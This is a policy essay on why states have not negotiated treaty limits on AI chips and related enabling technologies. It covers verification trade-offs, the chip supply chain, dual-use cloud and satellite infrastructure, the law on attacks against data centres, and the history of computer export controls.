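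The model also limits how much monitoring a treaty can allow. The more the inspecting state learns, the better it would do in a war or an arms race, and at some point it would rather use that knowledge than keep the deal. If that point comes when monitors can catch 60 per cent of attempted violations, a treaty is possible for the slower technology but not for the faster one, where no level of inspection is both thorough enough for one side and safe enough for the other.

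Coe and Vaynman found this trade-off in three settings. Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors in the 1990s because it believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their largest warships, which spies could count, but failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have needed inspections. Most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside. The arms races in these settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't show how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

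How hard a treaty on chips is to verify depends on what it limits. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material with a ban on turning it into weapons. The production ban is easier to check because the plants are large, few and slow, whereas a state could make the weapons quickly at any of many military bases. Building a data centre is like producing fissile material, and changing what its chips compute is like turning that material into weapons. In the model, λ is low for a limit on how much hardware a state has and high for a limit on how the state uses it.

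Counting the chips in a commercial data centre also reveals little about a country's war plans, whereas monitoring the computations might expose customers' data, valuable models and military work. Coe and Vaynman note that a state allowed a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than one allowed none, because cheating would make less difference. By the same logic, a high ceiling on compute would be easier to verify than a ban, since a small hidden cluster would matter less.

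Military data centres are the hardest case for either kind of limit. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that states may not want their chips at these sites tracked at all. Even a state that had declared all its chips would have to convince its rivals that no more were hidden on its bases.

Better sensors may not solve this. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that small satellites and AI can help check an agreement, but the same information can also give the monitoring side a military advantage. A more hopeful idea is to build devices that confirm compliance and reveal nothing else. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think states could eventually rely on six largely independent layers of verification, but much of the technology does not exist yet or has not faced serious attack.

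The trade-off would be a serious problem for a treaty on how states use compute, and perhaps a manageable one for a treaty on how much they own. It is less convincing as the reason UN forums have held no such talks. The United States and the Soviet Union still negotiated three times between 1978 and 1989 over a ban on anti-satellite weapons, though the talks stalled over verification. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the Space Shuttle, and the Americans could not work out how to prove that it was harmless. UN forums have never begun negotiations on AI chips. Diplomats may have foreseen the difficulty and decided not to try, but there is little direct evidence of this.

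### Forums made for weapons

The expert group on autonomous weapons works under a treaty that grew out of humanitarian law, which limits suffering in war and is mainly concerned with what a weapon does to people. The treaty's protocol on blinding lasers, for example, bans laser weapons designed to blind people permanently but not laser rangefinders. A diplomat in this tradition would naturally ask whether a drone can spare civilians rather than which processor it contains. Similarly, states told the UN Secretary-General that their approach was based on applications and use.

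But humanitarian concern has led to controls on a weapon's ingredients before. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war but left states free to make and store it. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also banned production and brought the ingredients under inspection.

Controls on nuclear and chemical ingredients served to enforce bans on finished weapons. An inspector who finds undeclared plutonium knows what the state is forbidden to build with it. States have not agreed to ban any comparable product made using AI chips. Even a ban on some autonomous weapons would be a poor basis for chip controls, since it would apply regardless of which processor the weapons used.

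Consensus rules are a weaker explanation. The Conference on Disarmament works by consensus and still negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 2009 it agreed on a programme of work that included negotiations on a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons, but Pakistan then kept the talks from starting. Consensus lets a determined state block negotiations on a subject, but it does not explain why the state wants to. Governments can also negotiate outside consensus bodies, as the supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did in the 1990s.

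Narrow mandates have the same weakness, because governments write them. Vagueness may add to the problem, since it is hard to write a mandate for "enabling technologies" if nobody has decided which ones matter. Project Ploughshares' *3 Key Takeaways from the Innovations Dialogue* reports that several participants at UNIDIR's first Innovations Dialogue in Geneva complained that it was unclear which technologies, and which aspects of them, people were discussing.

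### Suppliers, buyers and owners

A state that controls the supply of chips can deny them to a rival without limiting itself. A treaty would probably require it to accept limits or inspections too, so the state might prefer export licences.

Early nuclear history partly supports this. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, Congress stopped the government from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain. In 1953, after Soviet and British tests, President Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear technology, and the IAEA followed in 1957. So Washington first withheld the technology and turned to bargaining once others had it. The pattern is imperfect, though, because the United States also proposed international control of nuclear production in 1946, which the Soviet Union rejected.

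If chips followed the same course, suppliers might become interested in a treaty at about the time the hardware became difficult to control. Barnett argues that governments can track new AI chips fairly easily because so few factories make them, and that tracking would become much harder if production spread. Sastry and colleagues add that denying chips to a country encourages it to build its own supply chain.

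Export licensing can coexist with a treaty. Nuclear suppliers still license their exports, and they use the licences to make buyers accept inspections. Showing that chip suppliers avoid negotiation because licensing suits them better would require evidence of what officials considered and rejected, which the public record of the UN forums does not contain.

States without the technology have complained that controls are discriminatory, but non-nuclear states made much the same complaint in the 1960s, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty answered it by promising them access to peaceful nuclear technology. In 1967, West Germany worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage. According to Vaynman and Volpe, German officials also saw an advantage in inspections, which would show Moscow that they were not secretly building a bomb. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives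 states another reason to join by restricting members' trade in scheduled chemicals with non-members.

In both treaties, then, access was part of the bargain. The UN forums are not considering a comparable offer for chips. Sastry and colleagues sketch one possibility, a "compute reserve" in which a group of governments would buy most of the leading chips and control their release. Membership could be the main way to get advanced chips. They also warn that the reserve could give its members, or the officials who run it, far too much power.

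Private ownership is probably a smaller obstacle than it looks. Private industry holds most AI compute, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the cloud market outside China, as Sastry and colleagues report. The growing influence of private companies has been listed among the challenges of enabling technologies. But private companies also own most chemical plants, and inspectors visit them under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The industry pressed the convention's negotiators to protect its trade secrets, and the main American chemical trade association then supported ratification.

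Private ownership could even help arms control. Coe and Vaynman reason that inspections are less dangerous at sites that civilian firms own and run, if those firms play no part in national security. Cloud companies increasingly fail to meet this condition because their customers include armed forces. Military use of their services is therefore more of an obstacle than private ownership.

### The case that compute is unusually governable

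Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make compute easier to govern than the other inputs to AI, which are data, algorithms and skilled people.

- **Detectability.** A large AI cluster needs a lot of power and cooling. They calculate that a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips would draw more than 25 megawatts before counting the cooling.
- **Excludability.** Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Once someone has published an algorithm, anyone can copy it.
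- **Quantifiability.** An inspector can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. There is no comparable measure of talent.
- **Supply chain concentration.** A handful of companies control key steps in making AI chips, and some steps depend on a single company.

If this is right, chips should be easier to control than drones or cyber weapons. This is consistent with the dead-zone argument, because these properties make the hardware easier to find and count but don't make it easier to see what it is doing. Sastry and colleagues write that satellite images can reveal a data centre but not whether it runs AI. They add that a determined state might put one underground, although they knew of no AI supercomputer hidden that way.

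Training an AI model has been compared to enriching uranium because both turn an input that is hard to produce into something that can be useful or dangerous, and both need expensive facilities that outsiders could monitor. Chip production is more concentrated than production of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control, which have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

The nuclear analogy has limits, which its proponents acknowledge. A chip corresponds to the centrifuge rather than the uranium, because it does the processing and is not used up. Chips are not radioactive, so radiation detectors at ports cannot find them. And a person who downloads a trained model avoids the expense of training it, whereas someone who knows how to design a bomb still needs the material to build it.

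Most replies to Sastry and colleagues start from that last difference or from the falling amount of compute that AI requires. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train now would take about 10^25 in two years at the slowest rate and about 3 × 10^22 at the fastest. A treaty's threshold could therefore last for years or for months, depending on which estimate is right.

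*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also lists several ways to get more from a model without a large training run: letting it compute for longer when it answers, training a smaller model on a larger one's output, and adjusting an existing model, which typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that monitoring large-scale use would not be a lasting fix, because highly capable models also need less and less compute to run. By Barnett's figures, training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it can take only a few.

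Sastry and colleagues anticipated much of this. They conceded that AI of a given capability becomes harder to govern each year, but replied that the most capable models would keep needing more compute as long as increasing scale improves them. A treaty could then still cover whoever builds those models. This is a good answer to the worry that one side will get ahead, but it does little to address the worry that some fixed level of capability is dangerous in anyone's hands.

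These replies show that the number of chips is an unreliable guide to the danger, not that chips are hard to find or count. Nuclear inspectors hardly have this problem. For decades, the IAEA has treated 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough to make a bomb. The Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of controlled chemicals are nearly as stable, and states first added chemicals to them in 2019, 22 years after the convention took effect. By contrast, Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing compute thresholds at least once a year.

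### Which explanations hold up

| | Fissile material | Scheduled chemicals | AI chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banned end product | Nuclear weapons, for all treaty members but five | Chemical weapons, for all members | None agreed |
| Amount that matters | Kilograms, stable for decades | Set by schedule, rarely changed | Falls as methods improve |
| Military role | Narrow | Narrow | Broad and growing |
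| Civilian role | Mostly power generation | Broad | Broad and growing |
| Producers | Few | Many | Very few |
| What members gain | Peaceful nuclear technology | Easier trade in chemicals | No offer at the UN |

Governments controlled other ingredients despite private ownership, consensus rules and resentment over access, so these three factors are probably not enough to explain why hardware has drawn less negotiation. Humanitarian law explains the agenda of the autonomous weapons talks well, but it does not explain why governments have not started a separate negotiation on hardware.

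The difficulty of distinguishing civilian from military uses and the risk of exposing secrets are stronger explanations, though they apply mainly to rules on what states do with compute. Nuclear plants and chemical factories are also hard to tell from their military versions, but states tolerated inspections there largely because the weapons were isolated from the rest of the armed forces. Military AI is becoming more integrated with them. Chips also have no banned end product and no stable link between quantity and danger, so it is hard to say what an inspector should look for.

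Suppliers may prefer licensing, and governments may see little benefit in mutual restraint. Both explanations are plausible but remain conjecture. They may be the most important reasons, since they could explain why nobody has tried to negotiate and not just why an attempt would be hard. The issue may also be too new. Sastry and colleagues note that nuclear controls developed over decades, mostly in response to crises. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after the first bomb, whereas governments have treated AI chips as a major security concern for only a few years.

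## What a systematic examination would cover

The 2024 edition of Wenting He's UNIDIR survey covers eleven technologies, from superconductors to satellites. A systematic examination would have to start by shortening this list, because most of the technologies are either too experimental or too widespread for states to limit. AI chips are the main exception, since very few companies can make them.

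### Materials

Chipmakers are looking for alternatives to silicon because they are running out of ways to shrink silicon transistors. One family of crystals, the transition-metal dichalcogenides, forms sheets 0.7 nanometres thick, compared with 5 to 10 nanometres for typical silicon. Another candidate, graphene, is a single layer of carbon atoms that conducts very well but does not naturally switch off, as a transistor must. In early 2024 researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology made a graphene semiconductor that solved this problem.

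Of the alternatives to silicon, gallium nitride has the clearest military use. Chinese scientists combined it with diamond in a microwave chip that had 30 per cent higher power density than existing products. Such chips could improve radar, jamming equipment and weapons that disable electronics with microwaves. But Wenting He reported that most of these alternatives were still in the laboratory as of 2024.

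Superconductors carry electric current without resistance, so they lose no energy as heat. Most work only below about −263°C. "High-temperature" superconductors work above −196°C, the boiling point of liquid nitrogen, which is still far too cold for ordinary electronics. The main use of superconductors in computing is to build qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. A room-temperature superconductor could make chips and power grids far more efficient, but nobody had found one by 2024.

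Nanomaterials are between 1 and 100 nanometres in size. Carbon nanotubes might replace silicon in transistors, and tiny crystals called quantum dots might serve as qubits. According to Wenting He, nanomaterials can also make sensors for biological agents more accurate and allow them to use smaller samples. Such sensors could help soldiers as well as inspectors who verify disarmament.

Most of the risks alleged for these materials are civilian, such as lung inflammation or soil contamination from nanoparticles, and disputes over superconductor patents. An arms control negotiator would have little to count yet. The materials would matter more to arms control if one of them let a country make fast chips without today's specialised factories.

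### Microchips and sensors

Chips guide weapons, process intelligence and keep military units in contact. In the 2023 edition, Wenting He raised two concerns about them. Chips for phones and laptops can fall outside export controls, so a buyer can divert them into weapons. Someone in the supply chain could also alter a chip's circuits, which is hard to detect among so many legitimate components, and hardware flaws often cost far more to fix than software flaws.

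Phone chips are far too common to count under a treaty. AI chips are scarcer, and they are hard to replace because the best can be tens to thousands of times faster and more efficient than general-purpose processors.

Sensors convert something physical, such as heat, sound or motion, into a signal. Armed forces increasingly combine signals from several kinds of sensor, a practice called sensor fusion. This can give the crew of an armoured vehicle a view in every direction. The main drawbacks are that attackers can feed false data into networked sensors and that large volumes of data can slow a network.

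Quantum sensors are extremely sensitive because they use quantum states, which are easily disturbed. They could help a ship or aircraft navigate when an enemy is jamming satellite signals, and armed forces had tested them at sea by 2024. In July 2025, SIPRI's *Military and Security Dimensions of Quantum Technologies* described quantum sensors for navigation and for underground and underwater detection as nearing operational use.

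Experts at a UNIDIR meeting in April 2026 identified magnetometers and gravimeters, which measure magnetic fields and gravity, as among the most relevant near-term quantum developments for nuclear weapons (UNIDIR, 2026). A sensor that could reliably find submerged submarines would threaten the weapons that several nuclear powers count on to survive a first strike. This is a more traditional arms control problem than any that chips pose, and it depends on what the sensor can detect rather than how many a state owns.

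### From lithography machine to data centre

Companies such as Nvidia and AMD design AI chips, and other companies manufacture them. A factory coats a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine projects the pattern of one layer of circuitry onto it. Other machines etch the pattern and add new material. The factory repeats these steps for dozens of layers.

The finest chip patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes machines that use it. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes almost all advanced processors, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

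An AI processor would spend much of its time waiting for data with ordinary memory, so manufacturers place it beside high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips. Three companies make this memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

The next step is packaging, which joins the processor and the memory on a shared base with very short, dense connections. TSMC dominates here too. Koopmanschap and Barten found no alternative to its packaging process that was comparable in scale or in the share of chips that work.

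Server makers then mount the finished chips on boards and install them in racks in data centres. Ownership at this stage is less concentrated than manufacturing, but still not widely spread. The ten largest cloud providers are based in three countries, and the top three have 65 per cent of the world market, according to *Cloud Computing and International Security* (Mantellassi and Persi Paoli, 2024).

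There are also bottlenecks in the supply of raw materials. Wenting He noted that a few suppliers provide many of them, citing news reports about Chinese export curbs and about a quartz-mining town in North Carolina that a hurricane hit in 2024.

Wenting He treats this concentration as a weakness, since an earthquake or a war in East Asia could cut off the world's supply. States are responding by moving production home. Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at an organisation concerned with existential risks, think concentration would make an AI treaty enforceable. Inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and governments could halt production if tracking failed. They think nobody can currently build a secret factory for leading AI chips, because it would be too large and complex.

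Both views are reasonable, but they conflict, because each new factory is another site for inspectors to monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten also assess only technical feasibility, leaving aside law, commerce and sovereignty. The system would need the cooperation of the Netherlands, South Korea, the United States and Taiwan, and China does not recognise Taiwan as a state that could join a treaty.

### Cloud, edge and quantum computing

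A cloud provider uses software to divide one physical machine into several virtual ones, which it rents to different customers who generally do not know about each other. Some rent bare virtual machines and storage, while others rent a platform for building software or a finished application. An army can use the public cloud, have a private one built, or combine the two.

Military use of the cloud is well documented. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share the Pentagon's $9 billion Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability contract, and Amazon and Google have long-term contracts with the Israeli armed forces, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. An Israeli intelligence unit reportedly used Microsoft servers in the Netherlands to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls, until Microsoft cut off its access in 2025.

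One danger is that armed forces come to depend on a few companies, which may have technical failures or come under political pressure. Data held abroad is also subject to the host country's laws, and at least 40 states have some kind of rule about keeping data within their borders. The most important danger for arms control is that a government under sanctions could train AI on rented computers abroad, without importing any chips that customs officers could stop.

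Mantellassi and Persi Paoli went further than the compendiums by considering the implications for arms control. They proposed protecting the cloud through agreed norms, including norms against physical attacks. They also proposed developing "digital twins" of existing tools, meaning equivalents of export controls and verification that would work for rented computing. For example, governments could require providers to hold a licence before renting out more than a set amount of computing power for AI training.

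Mantellassi and Persi Paoli want the international community to be able to verify who is using the cloud and for what, which is much harder than counting hardware. They also warn that governing AI through computing power could strengthen the few countries that host most of it.

Edge computing instead processes data on or near the device that collects it. A drone that analyses its own video can keep working when an enemy jams its radio link, and it responds faster. But it has less memory and power than a data centre, and an enemy can capture it. Wenting He reported that, as of 2024, companies were making faster chips for phones and laptops and smaller language models to run on them. One defence company had unveiled an airborne data centre for processing intelligence in flight.

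Edge computing limits what a treaty on data centres could achieve, because a state could copy a model trained in a large, visible data centre to thousands of small devices.

Quantum computers are at a much earlier stage. A conventional bit is either 0 or 1, but a qubit can be in a combination of both. This lets quantum computers solve certain problems much faster, including one that underlies much of today's encryption. Intelligence agencies could collect encrypted messages now and read them once a powerful enough machine exists.

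There are two main defences. Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers and uses mathematical problems that quantum computers are not expected to solve easily. Quantum key distribution sends encryption keys in quantum states, so eavesdropping leaves traces. SIPRI reported that China and the European Union were already deploying quantum key distribution networks.

In 2024, Wenting He wrote that quantum computing had yet to show a definitive advantage over conventional computing. In July 2025, SIPRI cited expectations that quantum computers would solve problems of practical value within one to three years, or by mid-2028 at the latest. SIPRI's *An Introduction to Military Quantum Technology for Policymakers* described existing systems as error-prone and hard to scale. In May 2026, UNIDIR still considered many quantum technologies to be at an early stage.

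In *Quantum Technology, Peace and Security*, Malekos Smith and Persi Paoli (2024) expected quantum technology to improve surveillance and the protection of information, but also strain existing security arrangements. For now, states can reduce the danger that quantum computers pose to encryption by upgrading their own software, without an international agreement.

### Networks and satellites

Fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks carry more data with less delay than earlier networks. Armed forces can use them to connect vehicles, sensors and command posts. These networks also give attackers more ways in, because they connect more devices and rely on cloud software. Engineers completed the first specification of an improved version, 5G-Advanced, in June 2024. The standards for 6G, which may link ground networks with satellites, were still in preparation.

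The Internet of Things consists of networked objects such as meters, vehicles and cameras. Its military version connects sensors and weapons across a battlefield, which may improve targeting and reduce civilian casualties. A single insecure device can give an attacker access to the wider network, so armed forces are adopting "zero-trust" designs that check every user and device, even inside the network. Like phone chips, these devices are too numerous and ordinary to count under a treaty.

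Satellites are fewer and easier to see. Companies such as SpaceX place large numbers of them in low Earth orbit, where signals travel a shorter distance. Newer satellites exchange data by laser, which could be up to 100 times faster than radio and is harder to jam or intercept. Some can connect directly to ordinary mobile phones.

SpaceX's Starlink network shows how far an army can come to rely on a commercial service. According to Stanford Law School (2025), Ukrainian forces have used it for command, drones, targeting and battlefield communications, and its many satellites helped it withstand Russian jamming. SpaceX is also building Starshield, a separate military network. According to Leiden Law Blog, Starshield had about 200 satellites, compared with more than 10,000 for Starlink, and still relied on the main network.

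Commercial satellites also take pictures that armies can use. During the Iran war of 2026, the Chinese company MizarVision published imagery and analysis of US force movements. The American company Planet delayed the release of its images from the conflict, first by 96 hours and then by 14 days, according to the Lieber Institute's *From Imagery to Targeting* (2026).

### When a data centre or satellite becomes a lawful target

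Whether a dual-use data centre may lawfully be attacked was a mostly theoretical question until the Iranian attacks on Amazon's data centres in March 2026. The law of armed conflict has no intermediate category for dual-use objects, as the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026) points out. An object is either civilian, and protected from attack, or a military objective.

An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or disabling it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. This test comes from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the protocol, but the test binds them as customary law.

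Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* applies this test in detail. A data centre becomes a target only if an army is using that particular centre or is expected to use it, so a contract between Amazon and the army is not enough. Storing military intelligence or running AI that supports military planning would qualify. Having trained a military model would not, if the centre no longer plays any part in the model's use.

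Backups complicate the second part of the test. If the army keeps copies of its data elsewhere, destroying one centre still brings some advantage, but the attacker has less of it to weigh against civilian harm.

Iranian state television said that the Revolutionary Guards had attacked the centres "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy. But an attacker has to identify a military objective before attacking it and, on the prevailing view, must presume in case of doubt that an object is civilian. There is no public evidence that any armed force was using the buildings. The United States generally requires its contractors to keep defence data on American territory or military premises, but US forces might still have wanted computing power nearby, since distance adds delay.

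Vincent Boulanin of SIPRI told Euronews (2026) that the targets were very likely purely civilian, which would make the attack unlawful. Just Security agreed that it was unlawful if the targets had no military use, but said there was too little public information to judge. Accounts also differ on what was targeted. UNIDIR described all three data centres as targets, but some reports suggest that the one in Bahrain was damaged by a drone that hit nearby.

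Data centres shared by military and civilian users are more contentious. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 servers in one run military software. Under the dominant legal view, The Intercept (2026) reported, the whole facility can become a military objective. Lawyers disagree about whether an attacker must count the loss of the other 990 servers as civilian harm. The United States and Israel hold that it need not, because those servers are part of the target. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must count the loss and take feasible steps to reduce it.

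On either view, an attacker must consider foreseeable injuries and deaths among civilians who depend on the servers. A failure of medical services that endangered patients would count. Losing access to a banking app normally would not, although a lasting loss that left people hungry could.

Amazon divides each cloud region into separate zones so that a fault in one does not stop the others. Iranian drone strikes impaired two of the three zones in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, according to *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026). A customer who had copied data only between the two damaged Emirati zones would have had little protection.

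The same test applies in space. Stanford Law School argues that Russia may lawfully attack Starlink satellites that support Ukrainian operations, even though civilians use them too. Leiden Law Blog argues that this leaves the question open, because an attack could harm civilians in many countries out of proportion to the military gain. A single satellite is hard to divide into civilian and military parts, but a network of 10,000 is a different kind of target because disabling one satellite would achieve little.

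Armies must also take feasible precautions to protect civilians under their control from attack. The law professor David Koplow reads this as a duty to separate military from civilian satellites. Beaulieu (2023) disagrees, partly because a satellite is legally one object and partly because mixing the two is so common that most states would be in breach.

Separating military from civilian computing is more practical on the ground. South Korea has a dedicated military data centre, and Amazon makes modular ones for the Pentagon. An army that has to share data centres with civilian users could at least avoid those that hold health or banking data.

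Separation would also help inspectors tell military computing from civilian computing, though governments would be reluctant to open the military sites to them.

The law will not necessarily keep such attacks rare. American or Israeli forces reportedly hit a data centre in Tehran in March 2026, and at the end of that month Iran threatened a dozen American companies, including Microsoft, Google and the chip designer Nvidia, according to NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier*. UNIDIR warned that an army might also attack data centres in a neutral country if its enemy relied on them, which would widen the war. It is unsettled whether the engineers who run such centres could lose their civilian protection.

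### Gaps in the surveys

UNIDIR's surveys are strongest on what new technologies can do and weakest on the industrial equipment behind them. Wenting He's 2023 edition has one sentence on ASML's monopoly on EUV machines, and the 2024 edition does not mention it. Neither edition's chapter on microchips discusses high-bandwidth memory. Yet the production stages that supply EUV machines and high-bandwidth memory have the fewest remaining suppliers, so an agreement covering them would require monitoring the fewest factories.

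Electric power appears mainly as something that better chips would save. It deserves its own chapter, because a data centre cannot run without a large and steady supply. Power stations and grid connections limit where anyone can build a data centre, and an attack on them could shut one down without damaging its servers.

The chapters on connectivity cover mobile networks, the Internet of Things and satellites, but not undersea cables, which carry nearly all data between continents. Mantellassi and Persi Paoli mention cables and power only in passing. The omission is strange in a survey of neglected technologies, though cables are one of the few kinds of hardware that a treaty already covers.

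The 2023 edition had a separate chapter on cloud infrastructure. The 2024 edition merged it into the chapter on cloud computing to avoid repetition. The merged chapter suits readers who want to know what the cloud does, but people working on arms control need an account of the buildings that house it.

### Six questions for any enabling technology

An examination aimed at arms control could ask the same questions of each technology:

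1. What does it enable, and how much would a military lose without it?
2. Who supplies it, and how quickly could others start?
3. Can an outsider distinguish military use from civilian use?
4. What could the parties to an agreement count?
5. Which forum has a mandate to negotiate about it?
6. How could the parties check compliance, and what else would they learn?

AI chips and satellite communications make a useful comparison because they get almost opposite answers on supply and visibility.

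| | AI chips | Satellite communications |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it enables | Training and running AI, from medical scans to target recognition | Civilian internet access; military command, drones and battlefield links |
| Who supplies it | One maker of EUV machines, one dominant manufacturer, three memory makers | SpaceX has by far the largest network; other companies and governments run their own |
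| Distinguishing military use | Very hard, as a rented chip can change customers in minutes | Partly possible, as some satellites are purely military, but armies also use commercial ones |
| What could be counted | Chips, weighted by speed; data centres | Satellites, launches and ground stations |
| Forum with a mandate | None for limits; a voluntary UN norm covers tampering | UN talks cover weapons in space, not the size of networks |
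| Checking compliance | Factory records and inspections, but hidden chips are a problem | Telescopes and radar can track satellites, but not what they transmit |

Satellites would be easier to count than chips. A state could hide 10,000 chips in a warehouse, while satellites are visible from the ground. Since 1976, a UN convention has also required its parties to register the objects they launch. But chips are easier to control at the source, because a country can build its own rocket more easily than its own EUV machine.

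The third question has no good answer for either technology, so a treaty on either would probably have to limit the total amount, regardless of who uses it.

The list leaves out whether rival states would both be safer with less of the technology. They probably would not be safer with fewer communications satellites, because reliable links help governments control their own forces and talk to each other in a crisis. Few countries would give up civilian internet access to weaken an opponent's drones, either. Rules against attacking satellites make more sense than limits on their number. Whether both sides would be safer with fewer AI chips depends on how dangerous the most capable AI models turn out to be.

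The same questions rule out most of the other technologies on the list. New materials do not yet involve anything that can be counted. Ordinary sensors, phone chips and networked devices are already widespread. Powerful quantum computers might be countable as long as few companies can build them and many designs need extreme cooling, but upgrading encryption is a simpler defense against them than a treaty.

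### What horizon scanning can show

Horizon scanning is the systematic search for early signs of new technologies and their likely uses. Examples include UNIDIR's compendiums and its Watchtower. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Horizon Scanning 2026* (2026) drew on 192 scientists and technologists to assess where science will affect the UN's work.

A systematic examination can give useful warning. In late 2024, Wenting He noted that cloud companies might become legitimate targets if they served armies at war. Mantellassi and Persi Paoli called cloud infrastructure a "potentially alluring target" and urged states to agree on norms about physical attacks on it. Iranian drones struck cloud infrastructure about 15 months later. Nobody had predicted the place or the date, but governments that had read these reports had little reason to be surprised.

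Horizon scanning is less reliable at telling real advances from exciting announcements, since a survey that relies on news reports will repeat some of their hype. The 2023 compendium quoted a description of cubic boron arsenide as potentially "the best semiconductor material ever found". The 2024 edition mentioned the material only in a summary of the previous edition, and its new chapter covered graphene and other thin crystals instead. It also cited an article headlined "Military-Grade Encryption Broken by Quantum Computer", which is hard to reconcile with the edition's own statement that quantum computers had no definitive advantage.

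UNIDIR recognises difficulties such as the speed of research, political tensions that discourage countries from sharing information, and the ambiguity of dual-use technology. More scanning would help with the speed of research but would do little about the other two, because published research does not show how many AI chips a government has, which armies rent a particular data centre, or whether rivals would accept a limit. Answering those questions takes declarations, intelligence, inspections and negotiation.

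## What export controls on computing have shown

Governments have never limited computing hardware by treaty, but they have restricted its export since 1949. Officials have had to decide which computers are dangerous, set a numerical limit to identify them, and enforce it. A treaty would require the same work. The comparison is limited, because a state targeted by export controls has not agreed to follow them.

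### From CoCom to Wassenaar

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep Western technology from strengthening the armies of the Soviet bloc. Any member could veto another's sale. Until the mid-1980s, nearly every computer bound for a communist country needed government approval. That approval depended on politics as well as engineering. The Ford administration let the American company Control Data sell machines to the Soviet oil and gas industries. The Carter and Reagan administrations cancelled several large sales in response to the Soviet Union's human rights record and its invasion of Afghanistan.

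*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the US Commerce and Defense departments, judged these controls "effective beyond reasonable expectations". It found few cases in which a hostile state had secretly acquired and used a powerful Western computer. Such machines were rare, cost tens of millions of dollars and came from a few companies in allied countries.

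Some approved sales came with safeguards. Depending on the country, a licence might require 24-hour surveillance of the machine, checks on records of what it had computed, or limits on who could use it. These safeguards were an early way to monitor how a computer was used, not just who had it, and they required the buyer's consent. By 1992 there were five tiers. The United States and Japan required no safeguards of each other, little of Britain or France, and a written plan from South Korea or Sweden. Iran and other restricted countries would have had to accept every safeguard, but officials usually refused those licences, so they had few chances to try the strictest monitoring on an adversary.

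CoCom lost its purpose when the Soviet bloc collapsed, and its members dissolved it in March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 with Russia among its founders. China has never joined. Each member government decides on its own export licences, and none can veto another's sale. But members agree by consensus on the lists of military and dual-use goods, so adding an item requires Russia's agreement, which has been hard to get since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The United States therefore wrote its AI chip rules alone and persuaded the Netherlands and Japan separately to restrict exports of chipmaking machines.

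### Thresholds that technology overtook

By the mid-1980s, factories around the world were making personal computers by the million, and the US Commerce Department gave up controlling the simplest ones in January 1985. It kept its controls on supercomputers, but Japanese companies had begun to compete with American ones, so the US and Japanese governments agreed in 1984 to regulate supercomputer exports jointly. At first they worked from a list of about ten machines. Later they replaced the list with a speed threshold measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops).

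| Year | Speed above which special controls applied (millions of operations per second) |
| --- | --- |
| 1984 | 100, for newly developed machines |
| 1991 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1995 | 7,000 for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia; 2,000 for military buyers |
| 2002 | 190,000 for the same countries |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in the 11 years after 1991, although the figures are not perfectly comparable because the unit and the country groups changed. A single H100 chip now performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second, more than a million times the 1994 limit, although its operations are simpler.

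Officials usually raised the limit late and under pressure. In February 1993, an employee of Silicon Graphics, which made graphics workstations, challenged President Clinton in person because her company's products now counted as supercomputers. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed thresholds obsolete and suggested indexing them to performance. A treaty could include such an index, but its parties would have to accept that the permitted amount of computing power grows every year. An index would therefore suit a treaty meant to keep rivals level better than one meant to prevent access to a dangerous capability.

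Buyers could also get around a limit on the speed of exported computers by combining small machines. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* counted clusters of easily available workstations or personal computers as high-performance computers, along with traditional supercomputers.

### The 1995 study

Goodman and colleagues asked whether any threshold was both worth having and possible to enforce. They started from three premises. Some important military problems must need powerful computers, and hostile states must be capable of working on those problems, or there is no reason for controls. The computers must also have features that make them controllable, or there is no way to carry the controls out.

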